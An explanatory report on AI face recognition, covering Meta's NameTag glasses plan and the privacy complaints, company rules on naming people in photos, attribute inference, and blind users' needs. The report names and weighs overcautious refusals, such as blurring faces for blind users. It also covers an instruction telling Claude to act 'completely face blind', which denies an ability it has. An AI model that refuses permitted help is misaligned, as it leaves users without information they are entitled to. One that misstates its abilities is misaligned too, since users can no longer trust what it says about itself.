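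On February 13, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add the feature to its glasses, possibly that year. The feature, which employees called Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. According to MacRumors' summary of the report, Meta had been discussing a release since early 2025. An internal document from May 2025 described a plan to offer the feature to attendees of a conference for blind people before releasing it to the public, but Meta did not offer it at the conference.

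According to The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*, the document acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". It also presented the political moment as favourable, because civil society groups likely to attack the feature "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

Meta had not decided who would be in the gallery. One option was people the wearer already knew through a Meta platform, and another was people the wearer might not know but who had a public account on a service such as Instagram. Wearers reportedly would not be able to look up just anyone. Meta told the newspaper that it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before any release.

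A gallery of the wearer's connections might contain a few hundred people, whom the wearer could often have named anyway. A gallery of public Instagram accounts would contain many millions, mostly strangers, and would be more prone to false matches. Someone who opened a public account to share photos of their pottery didn't agree to be identified by name in the street.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the same day. It asked the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate and to keep the feature off the market. EPIC feared that wearers could blackmail patients they recognised at a clinic, track worshippers, or expose protesters to punishment. It argued that releasing the feature would be an unfair and deceptive practice, raise concerns under the law on children's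 online privacy, and appear to breach an existing FTC order against Meta. EPIC also wrote to privacy enforcers in nine states.

EPIC argues that Meta could restrict which names it shows to wearers and still use recognition itself to track people who never joined its services. This argument applies even to the smallest gallery. Whether such tracking could happen depends on where the templates are stored and who can access them, which neither wearers nor passers-by can see.

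On March 17 Senators Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden demanded information from Meta about the plan. Two weeks later EPIC and 63 other organisations wrote jointly to Meta, its manufacturing partner EssilorLuxottica, the White House and several regulators to oppose the plan. In May the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation into the glasses.

#### The code in the app

On June 4 *WIRED* reported that parts of the system were already on people's phones. Its journalists had examined the code of Meta AI, the glasses' companion app, which had more than 50 million downloads. Meta had added core components as early as January, but the feature did not appear to be switched on for consumers.

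According to Android Authority's account of the findings, the app contained three AI models that closely matched the face-matching steps described above. One detected faces, another cropped them, and the third turned them into templates that the app could check against templates stored on the phone. If it found a match, it would apparently alert the wearer. A version from May appeared to rename the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met".

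The system also stored unrecognised faces on the phone, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Any system of this kind must compute a template for a stranger before it can tell that the stranger isn't in the gallery. Including only friends in the gallery therefore limits whose names the wearer learns, but the software still analyses everyone in view. If it also keeps the strangers' templates, the phone gradually builds up a record of people the wearer has passed.

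Meta objected to how *WIRED* presented the discovery. A spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, said the code showed only that Meta was exploring such features, and that "nothing has shipped to consumers". Meta also said it was not building a central database of faces and would be open about any release. Daniels had a point, since consumers could not use the feature, but Meta had distributed working parts of it to phones while saying publicly that it was thinking face recognition through.

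The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, independently checked the code and confirmed the findings. It then found that an update on June 5, the day after the report, had removed the models, the databases for storing templates and the code for "Person recognized" alerts. Meta denied that the timing was related to the report. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, called the feature purely exploratory and said Meta had made no final decision, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). The EFF says Meta would not tell *WIRED* whether it planned to bring NameTag back or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

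The code shows that Meta had built software for matching faces on a phone, but it doesn't show whom Meta would have let wearers identify. The EFF described a system for identifying strangers, whereas the "Connections" text suggests one for remembering acquaintances. Either system could use the same three models with a different gallery of faces.

#### Meta's case for the feature

A month later, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, made the case for the feature in an interview. He said that the request Meta hears most from blind people is to know who is in the room (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said they wanted to identify people they knew, not to have a worldwide database of faces. Veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request because they struggled to remember who they were talking to and how they knew them.

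Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, but blind people do need help recognising friends. A sighted person who enters a room sees at once which friends are there, while a blind person may have to wait for them to speak. Sighted bystanders wanted assistive cameras to share no more than a sighted person would see. Recognising the user's friends roughly stays within that limit, but using a public Instagram account to name a stranger goes beyond it.

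Even a narrow feature would need a way for friends to agree to have their faces enrolled and to withdraw later, and the phone would need to discard strangers' templates at once. Some laws also protect such templates more strictly than ordinary photos.

In September 2026 two parents and their children filed a proposed class action against Meta in Illinois. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports their allegation that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photos of users and non-users to train and test NameTag. Non-users typically appear on these sites because somebody else posted their picture. If the allegation is true, Meta built NameTag partly with photos of bystanders who had never met anyone wearing the glasses.

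Wyden and Markey wrote to Meta again in October. Their inquiry concerns allegations that Meta's AI glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta trains AI models on the data, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. The senators gave Meta until November 25 to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

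## Should an assistant name the people in a photo?

Even without a feature like NameTag, an assistant needs a rule for answering "Who is this?" The strictest rule is never to name anyone in an image. A looser rule allows names for public figures only. A text-based rule allows the assistant to repeat a name that appears in the picture or that the user supplies, but not to work one out from a face. The most flexible option is to judge each request by its purpose and context.

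Requests to name someone in a photo differ, as five examples show. A customer wants the name of a café waiter, who wears a badge. A student asks who the politician at a rally is. Someone asks who a protester in a crowd is. A man sorting an old family album asks about a woman in a picture captioned "Rose, 1962". A woman uploads a profile photo from a dating site because she suspects the man writing to her is using someone else's picture.

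| Request | Never name anyone | Public figures only | Visible text or user's words | Purpose and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | No name, even from the badge | No name | First name, from the badge | First name, but no surname |
| Politician at a rally | No name | Name | Name only if a banner or caption gives it | Name |
| Protester | No name | No name, unless famous | No name, unless a caption gives it | Depends on who is asking |
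| Relative in an album | No name, even from the caption | No name | "Rose", from the caption | "Rose", and help with tracing her |
| Suspected impostor | No name | Name only if the face is famous | Only the name the match gave | A warning if the photo belongs to someone else |

Banning an assistant from naming anyone in a photo protects bystanders, such as a waiter or a protester. The ban barely affects a sighted man looking through an album of people he knows, but it prevents a blind man with the same album from asking the assistant who is in each photo.

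Allowing an assistant to name only public figures solves the student's problem but helps few other people. It helps the woman on the dating site only if the impostor used a famous person's photo, and a careful impostor would use a photo of someone unknown.

The text-based rule works for the waiter and for Rose. At the rally, it gives a silly result if no banner is in the frame, because the assistant then declines to name one of the best-known people in the country. On the dating site, it could do harm, because if the user writes "This is Mark" and the assistant describes Mark's smile and Mark's boat, it makes the false name more believable. The assistant should treat the name as the user's claim, which it can't confirm.

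The woman on the dating site needs to know whether the man writing to her is the man in the photo, and she doesn't need a name for that. An assistant with a search tool could look for other copies of the picture and tell her if it appears elsewhere under a different name, without passing that name on. The man in the photo is a bystander too, and he may not want messages from everyone the impostor has fooled.

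Judging by purpose gives the best answer to every request when the assistant knows the purpose, but it usually doesn't. The person asking about the protester might be a friend who wants to send her the picture or an employer who wants to fire her, and both could type the same sentence.

### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing to name strangers has four premises, each open to challenge: a name helps people who want to do harm, people benefit from being anonymous in public, assistants get names wrong, and assistants can't check why someone is asking.

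A user who learns the waiter's full name can look for his address, his family and his other workplace. But most people who ask are just curious or have forgotten the name of someone they met. Refusing disappoints all of them in order to obstruct the few who would track someone down, and those few can still use a face search engine such as PimEyes.

Whether refusing is still worthwhile depends on some quantities that can at least be written down. Let p be the share of requests that come from people who mean harm, q the share of those people who would get the name elsewhere anyway, H the harm that one of them would do with it, and B the benefit that a harmless user loses through a refusal. Refusing does more good than harm when

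p × (1 − q) × H > (1 − p) × B

Let H be the harm done when a malicious user learns a name, and B the benefit when an honest user does. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious and half of the malicious users would find another tool if refused. Refusal is then the better policy if H is more than about 2,000 times B. If nine in ten would find another tool, H has to be more than about 10,000 times B. Being stalked may well be that much worse than not learning a waiter's surname, so refusing to name the waiter may well be right under either assumption. Reading out the caption "Rose, 1962" in an album is better than refusing, because B is larger, at least for a blind user, and it is hard to see how a stalker could use the caption.

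The figures for p and q are invented. The people who would go elsewhere for a name are probably the most determined and so the most dangerous, which weakens the case for refusing. However, the formula leaves out people who never planned any harm but would act on a whim if they could get the name in two seconds, and counting them would strengthen the case.

One objection to the premise about anonymity is that these people were in public anyway, which Nissenbaum's work answers. Another is that the public sometimes benefits from identification. Someone who films a police officer hitting a protester has a good reason to want the officer's name. But the protester is in the same video, and an assistant that names the officer from his face could also name the protester for the officer's friends. Officers often wear a number so that people can complain about them without recognising them, and the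 text-based rule lets an assistant read the number out.

The evidence on assistants giving wrong names is old. In 2023 Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the company's image model might invent a name for a person "on the threshold of being famous", or give one technology executive's name to another. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports her remarks. Current models are several generations newer and probably make fewer such mistakes. That weakens one reason for refusing to name people, but a more accurate assistant is also more useful to a stalker. Hedging doesn't help much either, because someone who has waited months to confront the man in a photo may pay little attention to the word "possibly".

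Assistants answer many questions that could help a criminal, and they don't ask about the user's motive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, told them to assume good intentions in unclear cases and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If a user asked for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model was supposed to calculate it. A question about a waiter in a photo should arguably be treated the same way.

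One reply is that the instruction applied only when nothing else ruled out an answer, and OpenAI ruled out giving private information about people whatever the user's motive. Another is that asking would achieve little, because a stalker can claim to have found the waiter's wallet. OpenAI similarly said that if the model helped with political manipulation whenever a user claimed to be its target, people could get around the rule by pretending.

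An assistant can still give some weight to the user's purpose when the photo or the request contains evidence of it. For example, a photo of an album page with handwritten captions is hard to mistake for a photo of a stranger on a train. The assistant should give less weight to a purpose supported only by the user's word, and none when a lie would be enough to get a stranger's full name.

Together, the premises support a rule against supplying a stranger's name from a face or a search. They give much less support to refusing to read a badge, since the user can see it too, unless it is too small for the user to read. A model given a high-resolution photo may make out a name in the background that nobody in the café could have read from the user's table, and telling the user that name amounts to identifying a stranger.

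### Who counts as a public figure?

The student at the rally can fairly object to any rule that withholds the politician's name. But an exception for public figures requires defining who counts as one, and the companies' attempts to do so are rough. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision)*, a 2023 document about its first GPT-4 model that accepted images, describes testing whether the model could identify celebrities, politicians and public servants, "semi-private" individuals and private ones. For the public figures, OpenAI used existing research collections of celebrity faces and photos of members of the US Congress.

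Agarwal said the model could identify mainly people with a Wikipedia page, and that it recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but nobody else at the company. Her account suggests another test, which is whether the person has a Wikipedia page. A provider could apply this test easily, but it would measure fame rather than public responsibility, so an assistant could name some crime victims but not many town councillors.

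The same person can also be a public figure in one photo and not in another. OpenAI drew this distinction for contact details in 2025. Its models were to give a user in Toronto the mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal mobile number. Applied to photos, an assistant would name a politician at a rally but not in the waiting room of a fertility clinic, where her name and the place together reveal something about her health.

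An assistant can't tell whether a face belongs to a public figure until it has recognised the face. A rule that lets it name only public figures therefore limits which names the user learns, as a gallery limited to friends does, but the assistant still runs recognition on every face.

An opt-out has the same problem. Google let well-known people opt out of its celebrity recognition tool, and in 2023 OpenAI was considering something similar, Deccan Herald reports. Google's tool matches faces against a gallery, so Google can delete a person's entry. OpenAI's model has no such entry, so the company would have to keep a list of names for the model to withhold, and the model would still recognise the people on it.

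Clues in the scene, such as a lectern, a bank of microphones and a party banner, can suggest a public role without any analysis of the face. An assistant might name someone only if it recognises them and the scene shows them in that role. It would then name the politician at the rally but not at the clinic. The rule would rarely expose a guest giving a speech at a wedding, even if they stand at a microphone, because the model will hardly ever have learned their name. It would, however, be too strict with an actor's studio portrait, where naming does no harm, and the assistant could still give the wrong name to a speaker who looks like someone famous.

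### The companies' rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from using its services for face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and for "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". They also prohibit attempts to monitor or profile people, or to collect or distribute their private information, without authorisation. These rules would prohibit a shop from connecting its cameras to an OpenAI model to spot returning customers, or a user from compiling a file on a waiter. They don't directly address a user asking who is in a single photo.

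Part of this list overlaps with European law. The entry on real-time identification in OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* concerns law enforcement. OpenAI's own ban is not limited to law enforcement, so it also covers private customers.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations of the image feature, including trouble with rotated text and with the positions of chess pieces, but the list doesn't mention naming people.

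The Model Spec comes closer. The 2025 edition told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. That section covered details such as phone numbers and addresses but did not mention photos. Another section allowed models to rework material the user had supplied. For instance, a model could turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, because the user already had them. The model was not to fill in missing parts of restricted material. By that reasoning, an assistant may read the waiter's badge aloud but may not add his surname, which is roughly the text-based rule.

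OpenAI replaced that edition on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI organised the new edition around five values, one of which is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The waiter isn't a user, but he is affected, so this value gives a model some reason to consider him.

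Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in practice. He noticed that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on using root-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, to prevent the exposure of private personal information, and less on using them to prevent physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this change is for the worse. It may be an improvement for bystanders, but stalking is a case where exposing someone's information leads to physical harm, so a model needs to account for both.

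OpenAI has thus moved some way towards judging by context. This lets a model treat the album and the protest differently, but a bystander, a user or a regulator can't predict from the published values whether the model will name a particular person.

Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers says that Claude refuses to name people in images. Anthropic has changed how it gets Claude to do this. In 2024 it relied at least partly on the system prompt, a set of instructions that a provider places before every conversation. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt dated July 12, 2024: "Claude always responds as if it is completely face blind." People with face blindness cannot recognise faces, even those of family members.

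That instruction barred Claude from naming a person in an image or implying that it recognised them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the named person but could not confirm that the picture showed them. This would have served the woman on the dating site fairly well, since Claude would not have confirmed that the photo showed "Mark".

The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 has no such instruction among its rules on refusals, tone and users' well-being. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) mentions an "image_reminder", one of several messages the company may add to a conversation when a classifier (software that sorts messages by type) flags what the user sent. The prompt doesn't describe what this reminder contains. Anthropic seems to have replaced an instruction in every conversation with a mix of training and reminders that appear when needed.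 That would explain how the rule can also apply when developers use Claude without the system prompt.

Google has treated the same photo differently in different products. In July 2023 its chatbot, Bard, deleted any uploaded picture of a person and declined to discuss it, while its visual search tool, Google Lens, correctly named Sam Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* describes this contrast and reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot blurred faces for privacy but then recommended other services that could help the user find the person. Both companies have since changed or replaced these products. The examples are relevant to Meta, which has worked on NameTag, because a cautious chatbot does little to protect a bystander if the same company's glasses or search engine will supply the name.

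### May an assistant claim that it can't recognise faces?

In 2024, Anthropic told Claude to reply as if it could not recognise anyone. If Claude did recognise an actor, that reply misled the user about its abilities. The instruction made Willison wonder at the time whether the models that developers used, which did not receive it, were better at recognising faces than he had thought.

Some arguments favour having an assistant pretend that it can't identify people in photos. Anthropic published the instruction to do so, so it wasn't hiding the pretence. People also often use "can't" to mean "am not allowed to", as when a receptionist says they can't give out a guest's room number. And a user who believes the assistant lacks the ability won't keep trying to coax a name out of it.

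But few users read system prompts, and "I can't recognise faces" sounds like a technical limit. A blind user who believes it may conclude that no assistant could ever tell him which of his friends is in a picture. He also has no reason to complain to the company, because he doesn't think it chose the limit. OpenAI now asks its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America. A false denial would break that rule. In its April 2026 prompt, Anthropic also warns Claude against wrongly denying an ability, though in a different setting. Claude must check whether one of its tools could give it access to a user's location or files before saying that it has none.

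An assistant can follow the rule against naming people without saying anything false by replying, "I don't identify people from their faces." That is true whether or not it recognises the person. It has to give this reply every time, because if it answered "I don't know who this is" for strangers and "I'd rather not name this person" for celebrities, the second reply would reveal that it had recognised someone. The uniform reply also doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own ability, which may be unreliable.

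### What blind users lost in 2023

The objection to strict rules that is hardest to answer comes from people who can't see the photo. Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing GPT-4's image features in 2023, before OpenAI released them to the public. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in Wellington who ran an employment agency, used them in a hotel bathroom to learn from a single picture which dispenser held shampoo, which held conditioner and which held shower gel.

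It also changed how he followed other people's lives. The text attached to one social media picture described a "woman with blond hair looking happy". He learned from the model that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes.

Then the app stopped telling Mosen anything about faces, citing privacy as the reason for obscuring them. He was disappointed and felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. Deccan Herald reports that OpenAI was worried because the model could identify some public figures, and Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information. OpenAI also feared that the model would make unwelcome judgments about people's gender or emotional state.

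Be My Eyes, the company behind the app, responded publicly in September with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), which acknowledges that OpenAI had legitimate reasons for caution. The company asked for "basic facial and human descriptions", which the blurring had blocked along with identification. It was not asking for identification, which it expected to take longer because of the legal issues. Without descriptions, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance and enjoying family photos and social media, and they missed details in entertainment and news. Testers told the company that the omissions widened cultural gaps they were hoping to close.

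A woman who photographs herself to see whether her make-up has smudged isn't exposing a bystander, so blurring her face protects nobody. Family photos do include bystanders, but a sighted relative looking at the same picture would see that the baby is smiling, and no one would think the baby had lost any privacy. OpenAI's fear of wrong or intrusive judgments was reasonable, but it was a reason to describe faces carefully, and blurring them was a very blunt response.

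The blurring may also have protected bystanders less than it seemed to. A blind person who gets no answer from an assistant can ask a volunteer, who then sees the whole picture, including the faces.

*Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* reports on interviews with 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States, 14 of them totally blind. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Assistants were describing people again by then, but some participants found them too cautious. One woman complained about descriptions that left out skin tone or gender. She also said that she can't write a caption for a photo she wants to post if the assistant tells her only that it shows two people, because she needs to know that Jennifer is on the left and Rita is on the right. Another participant wanted help matching identities so that she could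 check who was in an image without guessing.

Only a few of the 21 interviewees raised this. The interviews covered privacy in general, and the researchers recruited only people who already used generative AI, so they would have missed anyone who had given up on it. Still, the two requests are modest. Both women asked about photos they meant to share or check, and the one who mentioned Jennifer and Rita already knew their names.

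The interviews also show why asking a sighted person is a poor substitute for using an assistant. These users often had to choose between an assistant and someone who would learn their private business. One participant used AI to understand a mammogram report that would otherwise have gone through her sister and brother-in-law. Another trusted AI less than her family but more than volunteers, and preferred it for tax documents late at night.

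They also had some concern for other people's privacy. One woman worried about photographing a roommate's belongings by accident. A man who worked with students kept their grades and documents out of Gemini. Another man felt awkward holding up his phone as a bus approached, because people might think he was photographing them.

Wrong names would hurt blind users more than most. A sighted user will usually notice if an assistant gives the wrong name for a friend, but a blind user may post the photo with two people's names swapped, or greet a stranger as an old colleague. AI can misread objects too, as when one participant photographed a pregnancy test and the AI read it as positive several times before reading further pictures as negative.

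### Equal access and the friends who agree

Mosen's principle, that a blind person should get the information a sighted person gets, is a good guide to most of these cases. A sighted customer can see that the waiter in the café is tall and bearded and can read his badge. She recognises the politician at the rally and her friends at a party, but she doesn't learn a stranger's surname by looking at him. Equal access therefore requires full descriptions, reading visible names aloud, and some way of recognising friends and well-known people, but it doesn't require naming the protester.

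An assistant could not name people only for blind users, because it has no good way to check who is blind, and demanding proof would itself be intrusive. People with face blindness or some brain injuries also struggle to recognise friends and would benefit too. Any rule on naming people has to be acceptable when anyone, including a stalker, can rely on it.

The text-based rule already mostly works for Jennifer and Rita. If the user knows that Rita was wearing a green dress, she can tell the assistant, which can write the caption from that clue alone, without using the faces. But this method fails when the user doesn't know what anyone was wearing, and it doesn't help when someone walks into a room and waves.

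A gallery of friends who have agreed to be included could fill that gap. Friends would enrol by taking a few pictures of themselves, and the user's phone would do the matching and immediately discard strangers' face templates. Participants in the interview study repeatedly asked for processing on their own devices, mostly to protect their own information, but it would also keep friends' templates away from the provider.

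The friend herself has to consent to being enrolled. If the user could enrol people from old photos, an abusive man could enrol the partner who had left him. Requiring the person to enrol in front of the phone prevents this, as long as the app can tell a live face from a photograph. Friends would also need a way to withdraw without the user's cooperation, because the user may be the person they most need protection from.

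False matches are a bigger problem among strangers than at a party, so the phone could require a closer match in the street, or display "This may be Rita" and let the user check by saying hello. Analysing strangers' faces harms them less than naming them would, but they haven't agreed to it, and they have to trust the company's claim that the phone deletes the result.

Blind users would bear a burden as well. A sighted person recognises neighbours and former colleagues without asking their permission, while a blind person would have to explain the technology to each of them and ask for a favour, which some would refuse. If Rose from the album has died, she can't agree to be in a gallery, so her family would have to rely on captions.

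A good description can partly make up for a missing name. Someone who knows the woman in a photo can often recognise her from "A woman with short grey hair and a walking stick is waving at you from the door", and the assistant can give that description even if she has declined to enrol.

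## What may an assistant say or guess about a stranger?

An assistant that never names anyone still has to decide what to tell the user about the people in a photo. It can describe what is visible, such as a beard or a school uniform. It can infer a fact from evidence in the image, which researchers call attribute inference. Or it can guess at something the image gives no basis for, such as a person's honesty or sexual orientation.

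Suppose that in the café photo a box of pills is lying next to the friend's plate.

| Person | Description | Inference | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | He is wearing an apron and a name badge | He works at the café | He is dishonest |
| Friend | She is pale, and there is a box of pills by her plate | She takes the medicine named on the box | She is unhappy in her marriage |
| Child | The blazer has a crest on it | The child goes to a school nearby | The child is a troublemaker |

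An assistant can move from description to speculation in small steps. "Her eyes are half closed" describes the friend. "She looks tired" interprets her face. "She is ill" is a conclusion, and a bad night or harsh lighting would explain her appearance equally well. If the assistant then suggests that she is depressed, it is making a claim that the photo doesn't support.

An assistant can test a claim about someone in a photo by asking what in the picture would probably be different if the claim were false. The name on a medicine box is evidence of what a friend takes, because the box would probably have another name on it if the friend took another medicine. A waiter's face is not evidence that he is dishonest, since it would look the same if he were honest.

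The user's wording can lead a model to guess about a person instead of just describing the picture. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 computer-generated pictures of people at work or in everyday activities. Each model described every picture once after a neutral request, and nine more times after a hint that the person might have a particular kind of disability. In one example, the neutral request produced a description of someone working at a computer in a tidy office. After a hint about mental health, the same person was described as seeming "withdrawn and tense", and the lighting as a possible sign of anxiety.

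With the hint, Gemini 2.5 Flash added unsupported claims in 41% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 39%, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B in 94%. GPT-4o did so in only 3%, but it fully or partly declined to describe the person in 42%. Another language model made these judgments by comparing the texts without seeing the pictures, and annotators with experience of disability checked its reliability. If a user writes "my friend has been depressed, how does she look here?", the assistant may therefore present the user's own suspicion as an observation. Panda and colleagues reduced the problem with more specific instructions and extra training.

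### Why a correct inference can also do harm

An inference about someone in a photo can expose her if it is right and misrepresent her if it is wrong. If the assistant works out from the pill box what the friend is being treated for, the user learns something the friend may have chosen not to mention. If the assistant gets it wrong, the user may start treating the friend as ill, or tell a mutual acquaintance, and she can't correct the mistake because she doesn't know anyone made it. As with names, better models don't solve the problem, because they misrepresent fewer people but expose more.

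Guessing a stranger's character from a photo also resembles physiognomy. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) describes this as the purported practice of reading character, intellect or moral worth from a face, and notes its long and troubling history. Some researchers still look for correlations between faces and traits such as political views or sexual orientation. A correlation across thousands of photos may offer some evidence about these traits, but it may come from hairstyles, make-up or camera angles, and it is a poor basis for a claim about one person.

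This is worse when a trait is uncommon. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have some trait, and a model classifies 80% of people correctly, whether or not they have it. It would flag 40 of the 50 people who have the trait and 190 of the 950 who don't. Only 40 of the 230 flagged people, or 17%, would have the trait. A user who heard that the model was "80% accurate" would probably trust the label far too much.

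Refusing to say whether someone is gay may not be enough. *Physiognomy Revisited* points out that a model that refuses may still agree to edit a face so that it "looks gay". The paper used computer-generated faces in its experiments and found similar patterns with criminality. Such an edit to the waiter's photo would add a stereotype to his face but no information about him.

When a user asks for a guess of this kind, the best reply is that a photo can't show the answer. "I'm not allowed to say" is worse because it suggests that the assistant has an answer and is withholding it.

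### Health, emotion and age

Some facts about a stranger's health are visible in a photo. When a blind user asks what is in a picture, the assistant should mention that a man is using a wheelchair if it matters to the scene, but naming the condition that led him to use it would be a guess. Panda and colleagues report that a journalism style guide similarly recommends mentioning disability only when it is relevant. Pill boxes are harder because an assistant may normally read visible text aloud, but medicine reduced people's willingness to share a photo more than any other object that Akcay and colleagues tested. An assistant asked to describe a lunch photo that includes a pill box could leave out the label and read it only if the user asks what the box is.

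Inferring something about a person's health from a photo sometimes helps that person. If someone is lying on the pavement and the user asks what is going on, the assistant should suggest that the person may need help. Withholding this to protect the person's privacy would work against their interests.

When describing emotion, the assistant can usually stop at the expression. "She is frowning and looking away from the camera" tells a blind user roughly what a sighted friend would see, and the user can interpret it better than the assistant can, because the user knows what the two of them were talking about. The assistant can also say "happy" instead of "smiling", since the two are very close, but "She is pretending to be happy" is a guess about feelings her expression doesn't show.

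Most useful descriptions of a person include a rough age, and giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. An assistant may also need to estimate age without mentioning it, because it should be more careful about where a child goes to school than about where an adult went on holiday. Forbidding all inference about age would remove this protection for children.

### Ethnicity, religion and immigration status

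An assistant that says a person has dark skin and braided hair is describing what the photo shows. Stating the person's ancestry or nationality is an inference, and often a bad one, because a tourist can look the same as someone whose family has lived in the city for four generations.

When a photo hints at someone's religion, the assistant can describe what is visible without saying what it means. A woman may wear a headscarf because of her faith, because of the rain, or because she has lost her hair to chemotherapy. When the evidence is much stronger, as with a man in vestments at an altar, refusing to say "priest" would be silly. But a list of everyone seen entering a mosque would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it were accurate. Partly because of such risks, EU data protection law gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin and religion.

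Unless a document in the photo states someone's immigration status, an assistant could guess it only from skin colour, clothes or the kind of work the person does. For example, a user might ask whether the man washing dishes at the back of a café looks like an illegal immigrant. If the assistant says yes, the authorities could investigate him even if he is a citizen, or deport him if the guess is correct. The assistant should reply that nobody can tell this from a photo. If his residence permit is visible on the counter, the assistant should not volunteer what it says.

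### When to mention race or gender

Blind users may miss these details when an assistant leaves them out. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) examined how blind people used Be My AI, the image-describing assistant in the Be My Eyes app. It found that the assistant did give people's gender, approximate age and ethnicity, with phrases such as "late twenties or early thirties" and "East Asian".

Eight participants reported problems with the accuracy or sensitivity of the assistant's descriptions of people. One said it had got a person's gender wrong because a hidden ponytail made their hair look short, and another said it struggled with people who didn't fit typical gender norms. A mother reported that it had overestimated her daughter's age by a year.

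Mentioning race or gender is useful when the user has to pick someone out, write a caption or follow what a picture is about. It is presumptuous when it is irrelevant to the user's question, such as one about the menu, or when the assistant mentions the race of the one Black person at a table and nobody else's. "A woman with short hair and light brown skin" is usually a reasonable description, as long as the assistant accepts a correction. If the cues are mixed, the assistant can say "a person with short hair in a grey suit" with little loss of information. Leaving race and gender out of every description would avoid some wrong guesses, but it would deprive blind users of useful information about every picture of people.

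### How much can models infer from ordinary photos?

Research on vision-language models and personal attributes began with photos that mostly had nobody in them. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected pictures that people had posted on Reddit, such as photos of their rooms and kitchens, and labelled what a careful human could work out about the person who posted each one. The 554 labels covered eight attributes, including sex, age, income and home location. In one example, a football team's logo on a dormitory wall pointed to Wisconsin.

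GPT-4V, the best of the seven models, got 77.6% of the labels right when the researchers worded their questions so that it would not refuse. It did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). It still reached 76.4% on images that showed no part of a person, so blurring a face would not have prevented these inferences. Processing the whole set cost $12 and took five minutes, while people had taken about 40 hours to label it.

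Tömekçe and colleagues kept only attributes that a human had already inferred, and many ordinary photos contain no clues to such attributes, so the 77.6% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4V could profile three quarters of the people on Reddit. GPT-4V is also long out of date.

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used less selective material, 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China. The researchers asked seven models about the person who made each video and allowed "unknown" as an answer. They also tested single frames, which are closer to a photo sent to an assistant. For comparison, 60 people watched ten videos each and answered the same questions.

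| Attribute | Random choice | Qwen-VL-Max, one frame | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one frame | People, whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 75% (29% unknown) | 88% (86% unknown) | 67% |
| Age group | 17% | 47% (24%) | 66% (77%) | 56% |
| Education | 20% | 40% (35%) | 46% (80%) | 38% |
| Marital status | 25% | 56% (68%) | 67% (96%) | 48% |
| Income group | 17% | 15% (32%) | 17% (85%) | 23% |
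| Home location | – | 21% (33%) | 24% (80%) | 31% (33%) |
| Occupation | 5% | 27% (30%) | 40% (74%) | 30% |

The accuracy figures leave out the "unknown" answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an answer about marital status for only 4% of frames, and two thirds of those answers were right. The human participants never answered "unknown" except about location, so they guessed at the hard cases too. Zhang and colleagues call the models' abilities superhuman, but their results for single frames hardly support this. Both models did no better on income than picking a group at random.

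An assistant is right to answer "unknown" most of the time, since most pictures don't contain the answer. Qwen-VL-Max, a less cautious model, named an occupation for 70% of frames, and nearly three quarters of those answers were wrong.

Models sometimes justified their guesses with stereotypes. One model inferred from the slow, low camera movement that a video's maker was a woman, and that she was single because no companion or relative appeared. Zhang and colleagues also hid objects that a model had cited as evidence, to see whether its answer changed. For some attributes, the cited objects had little effect on the answer, and mobile phones misled the models even when the models cited them as important. An assistant can therefore give a plausible explanation for a claim about the waiter without having reached the claim that way.

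#### Several photos of the same person

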